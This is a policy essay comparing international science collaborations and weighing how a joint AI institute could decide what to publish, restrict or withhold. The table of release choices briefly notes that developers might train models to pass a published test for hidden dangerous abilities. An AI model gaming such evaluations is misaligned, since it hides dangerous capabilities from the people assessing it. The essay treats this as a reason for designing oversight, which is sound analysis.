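Joint projects are easier to start when the research is far from practical application. Sweden and Switzerland joined the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) but refused to join the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) because they thought working on a rocket would compromise their neutrality. The renewed science agreement between the United States and China similarly excluded AI and quantum computing. When research is far from application, countries also worry less that their partners will gain more than they do.

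Basic science did not save CERN's link with Russia. Its distance from application may even have made the link easier to cut, since no government lost electricity, weapons or satellites when the Russian institutes left. The space station partnership survived even though the station had far more strategic value. Ariane shows that several states can build even a strategically valuable rocket together if one of them is clearly in charge.

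Mutual dependence has a better record, but only some kinds of it have kept partners together. Every stage of ELDO's rocket depended on the others, and ExoMars could not land without Russia, yet neither partnership lasted. On the space station and at ITER, a sudden break would have damaged something the partners had already spent billions on. Partnerships are therefore better judged by what each side would lose if cooperation stopped tomorrow. CERN stood to lose about 0.2% of a year's contributions and some skilled people, while the space station's partners might have lost the whole station. By this measure, a shared AI laboratory would be fragile, since members that left could keep their chips.

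Rules about leaving matter most when some members want to remove another, and they help to explain why Russia is still in ITER but not at CERN. ITER's history supports this. The United States left the design phase in 1999, before the present agreement existed, and rejoined in 2003. No member has left since the agreement took effect. However, the International Space Station's partners stayed together even though they could leave easily, and CERN's Council chose not to end the Dubna agreement when it could have. A rule like ITER's, which prevents the other members from expelling Russia, would also protect a member of an AI laboratory that used the laboratory's models to attack the others.

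Political patrons clearly helped CERN early on. Lynn and Salzman note that its founders included Nobel laureates and other respected scientists who could win over their own countries' diplomats. SESAME benefited from similar people. The atomic scientists of 1946 were famous, well organised and influential in Washington, but they could not save international control of the bomb. Patrons may also help little when scientists disagree among themselves. In 2022 CERN had as much prestige as any laboratory in the world, but many of its physicists wanted the break with Russia.

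Dubna's different treatment suggests that the four conditions leave out the effect of having several member countries. Dubna did the same kind of physics as the Russian institutes and was just as easy to cut off, but ending its agreement would also have hurt members that had not invaded Ukraine. That gave the Council a reason to spare Dubna, even though Russia dominated the institute.

### What eight cases can establish

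Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, which eight cases cannot cover, so many different rules would fit the same outcomes. The cases are also far from a random sample. People remember SESAME because it is surprising and ELDO because its rockets exploded, while hundreds of ordinary agreements lapse or continue without anyone studying them. The outcomes for CERN's Russian link, Dubna, ITER and the space station also depend heavily on how governments reacted to one war.

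CERN's break with Russia shows that basic science is not always safe from politics, and the space station shows that strategic projects do not always split rivals. A few such cases can disprove a universal rule, but they cannot show how likely the next project is to survive. Close comparisons, such as the space station with ExoMars or Dubna with the Russian institutes, are more informative than counts of successes and failures because more of the circumstances are the same. Even these comparisons do not rule out other explanations. ESA, for example, would have found it hard to leave the space station while NASA wanted to stay.

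| Case | Purpose | Mutual dependence | Rules for leaving or expelling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Control of nuclear technology | None; work never began | Punishment for violators, with no veto | No agreement in 1946 |
| ESRO | Space science, later also applications | Moderate; shared satellites and budget | Free to leave after the first eight years | Became part of ESA in 1975 |
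| ELDO | A satellite launcher | High in design, but little to lose by stopping | Each state kept control of its own stage | No satellite in orbit; wound up from 1973 |
| CERN and Russia | Basic physics | Low by 2022 | Five-year agreement; six months' notice to stop renewal | Ended in November 2024 |
| CERN and Dubna | Basic physics | Low | Separate agreement that CERN's Council could end | Continues, but with no new projects |
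| ITER | Fusion energy | High during construction | No expulsion; leavers still pay for construction | Russia was still a member in 2026 |
| International Space Station | Research, prestige and keeping rocket engineers employed | Very high, though falling | One year's notice to leave | Russia agreed in 2023 to stay until 2028 |
| SESAME | X-ray research | Moderate; a shared machine in Jordan | Members can leave | Israel and Iran were both still members in May 2026 |

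## How could an institute share some results and protect others?

An AI or quantum institute would sometimes produce results that its members wanted to keep secret, so they would need rules on what to publish and who may see the rest.

Suppose one team at such an institute develops a method for testing whether an AI model has a hidden dangerous ability, such as planning attacks on power grids. Another team develops an algorithm that cuts the time a large supercomputer needs to recover a single key of a common cipher from a million years to a month.

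### Two results and five choices

Neither team should decide alone, since researchers want credit for what they find. An intelligence agency would be a poor judge of the cipher result because it might want to use the attack. A fair panel would include an outside specialist to check the result, a security expert who knows how attackers work, and someone from the banks or hospitals that would deal with the damage. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for their European institute, in which a board of independent experts would advise on releasing models and representatives of the member governments would approve the most important releases.

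The panel must first check whether the results are correct. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a full attack is easy to check if it takes only a few hours on a weaker version of a scheme, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only speeds up an impossibly long calculation is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. The panel could check the testing method by trying it on models whose hidden abilities the panel already knows, including some that the team has never seen.

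The panel would then have five choices:

| Choice | Testing method | Cipher algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Every developer can use it, but some may train models to pass | Defenders learn what to replace, and attackers get a working tool |
| Delay | Useful only if developers need time to fix a flaw it reveals | Users can change ciphers first, if someone warns them |
| Structured access | Developers submit a model and get a score without seeing the questions | Works badly, since anyone who can run the algorithm freely can break keys |
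| Members only | Models from other countries may go untested | Members can protect themselves, and also spy on everyone else |
| Secrecy | Helps nobody outside the institute | Users keep trusting a weak cipher until a rival finds the same attack |

The institute should probably publish how the testing method works and keep a changing set of test questions private. It could warn users of the cipher to replace it, and hold back the algorithm until most of them have. Even the warning has a drawback, because rivals would learn from it where to look.

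The panel can make two kinds of mistake. It can release something dangerous, at a cost *D*, or withhold something harmless, at a cost *W*. If *p* is the chance that the result is dangerous, release is the better choice when *pD* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

*p* < *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

If *W* is 30 and *D* is 10 for the testing method, the panel should release it unless the chance of danger is above 75%. If *W* is 5 and *D* is 100 for the cipher algorithm, the limit is about 5%. These limits assume that withholding a dangerous result does no harm. If users of the weak cipher would suffer a loss of 60 because nobody warned them, the cipher algorithm's limit rises to about 11%.

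A review panel cannot take back a released result, so it should delay release in doubtful cases. The delay needs a deadline, because cautious reviewers will otherwise let it run on. For example, a 1980 US National Science Foundation grant to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman gave the government 60 days to decide whether to classify a result.

In 2026, AI companies published some cryptographic findings and withheld details of others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose the methods behind the weaknesses they had reported to the government, or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also brought forward the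 replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

### The 1980s review of cryptography papers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which reportedly asked those two companies to suspend their cryptography research, agreed to a milder arrangement with academics in the early 1980s. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, traces this arrangement to a dispute that began in 1977, when an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at its conference might break arms-export law. The conference went ahead. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or risk prison, but it withdrew the order after protests.

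In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of nine people, including Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The government would choose all five members, two through the NSA's director and three through the president's science adviser. But authors and journals would be free to ignore any advice.

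Davida, the only member to dissent, thought it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. According to Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, he also thought electronic spying on businesses, which needed better encryption, was the greater danger to national security.

The agency rarely objected. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers by Wallerstein's count, or 35 by Landau's, and both say it raised concerns about two. By January 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500. Landau reports that at least one researcher had decided not to publish because of an NSA request. An NSA spokeswoman said in 1989 that the agency approved about 93% of papers. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the procedure still in effect, with few requests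 for changes and no apparent long-term harm to academic research.

Pierce (1984) had concluded the opposite in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, arguing that the scheme had failed because researchers largely ignored it. The 500 submissions suggest that he judged it too early. They do not show that the review made anyone safer, because an author with an alarming paper could choose not to submit it. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

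A later case shows how review can go wrong. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli computer scientists who had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. They had presented the work in Israel, Europe and the United States the summer before. The government soon cancelled the order, apparently with help from the NSA, whose cryptographers knew the work was public.

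The other case involved a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle of Xerox. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish, while the agency said it had no record of a review. Merkle had asked colleagues for comments, and one of them gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites worldwide. A review panel needs members who know the field, but each extra reader might leak the paper.

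Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would work in other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI has far more papers, and no government agency understands the field as well as the NSA understood cryptography. A single institute could come closer to the conditions in cryptography because it would review only its own work. It could also make review compulsory more easily than a government can. Pierce argued that requiring private cryptographers to get a licence before publishing was unconstitutional, but noted that American courts had accepted such limits on people who agreed to them in an employment contract.

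### Access without a copy

Sharing a model differs from publishing a paper because an institute can let people use the model without giving them its weights. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose three stages for their institute. It would begin by releasing its models openly. Once its models became too dangerous to release openly, it would license the weights to qualified firms in exchange for research funding. For models that raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and run the models for customers itself.

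Only the last stage is structured access in the strict sense, because the licensed firms would have their own copies of the weights. If each firm had a 2% chance per year of having the weights stolen, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft among 20 firms would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33% a year. Running the model centrally would avoid this risk, but the institute could then see what its users were doing and refuse access to its critics. Outside researchers would need a right of appeal, and some would need to inspect the weights on the institute's own machines.

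### Members, partners and outsiders

The same blueprint sorts countries as well as models. The institute's full members would be the EU and the other countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), such as Norway, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would have votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and could use models over the internet and join less sensitive research. Universities and companies in other countries could take part in particular programmes under strict security rules. A company from a full member state could still lose access if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government.

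Leicht has a similar idea for a coalition of middle powers. Countries outside the core could pay for guaranteed access one level below the members' own, but would not get full votes, because too many voters would slow decisions.

Petropoulos and colleagues compare their tiers to CERN's full members, associate members and observers, but the comparison is only partly right. CERN's tiers mainly affect who votes, who pays and whose companies can win contracts, and a physicist in a country with no CERN status can still read the results. In the blueprint, the tiers also determine who gets the results.

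An institute might publish 90 of its 100 projects and still be mainly a club if the other ten used 80% of its computing power, so counting publications could hide the change. It could also become a club gradually, without a vote, as its models became more capable and more of them met the threshold for restricted access. To prevent this, members could require a vote each time a programme moved to the higher security level, and let the restriction expire unless they renewed it.

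### Contracts, quotas and shares

Members also want something back for their money. CERN generally buys equipment from the lowest bidder that meets its specification. If a country has had few contracts, one of its companies can win a contract by matching the lowest bid, if its own was close. Under ESA's fair return rule, a country that pays 10% of a programme's cost should get about 10% of the contracts. Members of a jointly owned company would get shares in it.

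Suppose the institute needs a cooling system. A company in state A offers one for €10 million, and a company in state B offers one for €11 million. State B has had few contracts so far.

| | CERN's approach | Fair return | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €10 million | €11 million | €10 million |
| What B gets | The contract, if its company matches the price | The contract | Part of any later profit |
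| Effect on loyalty | Modest; B has a chance but no guarantee | Strong while contracts keep coming | Strong if the shares are valuable and B can't sell them early |
| Effect on openness | Little | Little | Owners lose money if the institute gives its products away |

Fair return costs 10% more in this example, and it can lead managers to split up a job so that every country gets a piece. But governments care about contracts, and Denmark and Spain threatened to leave ESRO over them. Fair return would suit an AI institute less well than a space agency because most of the money would go on chips, which companies in the member countries mostly don't make. The members could share out only the rest, such as buildings, power supply and research posts.

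Shares would also ease concerns about relative gains. In the earlier example of an applied project, state A gained 1 and state B gained 4, so A refused. If the whole gain of 5 came as company profits and the states split it equally, each would get 2.5 and A would have no gap to worry about. But some gains do not show up as profits, so B would still get more out of the technology if it had better factories.

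The main drawback of shares is that they reward secrecy. A government that expects a dividend from an AI testing method will want to sell it, even if giving it away would make the world safer. Shares are therefore much better suited to an institute that makes products than to one that does safety research.

### Votes, keys and the cost of leaving

CERN gives its members equal votes, but large contributors to an AI institute might insist on more. Petropoulos and colleagues propose weighting votes partly by investment and requiring a large majority for major decisions. Suppose five states pay 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the cost, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes. The largest state could block any decision alone if all votes were allocated in proportion to payments, but it would have only 30% of the votes and need an ally if half were allocated that way and half were divided equally.

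Votes matter little if the host state can seize the computers or order the staff to cut off foreigners. A treaty could protect the institute from such orders, as CERN's does. Leicht would also spread the project's sites across several cities, partly so that no single jurisdiction has too much of it. But Project Tapestry's results suggest that training one model across distant sites can make it worse, so the members might prefer to train in one place and store copies of the finished weights elsewhere. No host could then deprive them of the model, although each copy would be another target for thieves.

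The members could encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among five states so that at least three would have to act together to unlock them. The host could then not open a stored copy alone. Encryption does not protect a model while it is running, because the chips need the unencrypted weights, so the host would still need to accept foreign guards and engineers in the data centre.

An institute must also discourage members from leaving. Leicht would have states commit most of their resources permanently and limit how soon they can sell their shares. Suppose staying is worth €2 billion to a member, and the United States offers it €3 billion in data centres and trade benefits to leave. The member would accept, unless leaving also meant giving up shares worth €4 billion. ITER's rule that members who leave must still pay their share of construction costs also discourages leaving.

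Such rules may deter states from joining, and they cannot recover knowledge, because a departing member's scientists take home everything they have learned. The blueprint would also let members suspend or expel a state that passed on technology without permission, which ITER's members cannot do. But if an expelled state lost its shares, the others would profit from expelling it. An independent tribunal should therefore have to find a serious breach first, and the forfeited shares could go to a fund that the remaining members cannot spend on themselves.

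### The risks of one central body

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the related question of whether one international organisation or many should govern AI. Its evidence comes from trade and environmental agreements rather than laboratories, but much of it applies to an institute that combines research with security rules.

A central body has more influence and costs less to run, because separate bodies would each have to hire the same kind of scarce experts. It can also stop bodies from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, while other agreements were trying to slow climate change.

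But central bodies are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Central bodies also give lobbyists a single target, and a failed one can discredit better later proposals. One that survives but achieves little may be worse, because it hinders the creation of a replacement. Cihon and colleagues think good design can reduce these risks, for instance through regular renegotiation or rules that expire.

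They also describe a conflict between breadth and depth, in which strict rules keep countries out and rules that everyone can accept tend to be weak. A single institute would face this conflict whenever it admitted a member, because a country welcome in its open research might pose an unacceptable risk if it had access to the institute's most dangerous models.

### One institute or two?

Petropoulos and colleagues propose keeping open and protected work in one institute, which they compare to a building with a public lobby and a vault. The main advantage is that knowledge could pass easily between the two. People who develop tests for AI models need to try them on the most capable ones, and a single management could arrange access quickly.

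A single institute can share most of its results and protect the rest if dangerous results are rare. The NSA raised concerns about roughly one paper in 20 in the first years of its review, and a panel can handle that many without changing how everyone else works. An academic computing centre or a laboratory that studies older models could work this way.

An institute that trains frontier models or looks for ways to break ciphers would routinely produce dangerous results. It would need to vet its staff, limit visitors and perhaps exclude some nationalities, and these rules would tend to spread to everyone who shared its buildings and networks. A leak of protected work could also lead governments to close the open research. The protected work should therefore have a separate body with its own staff, site and budget.

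Two bodies would also ease the conflict between breadth and depth, since many countries could join the open one and a few could accept strict rules in the protected one. The split would mean paying twice for some computers and experts. The protected body would be tempted to keep all its findings secret, so a joint panel with a majority from the open body should review what it withholds. European governments made a similar division in the 1950s. CERN did particle physics, and Euratom, which six states agreed to create in 1957, dealt with atomic energy.
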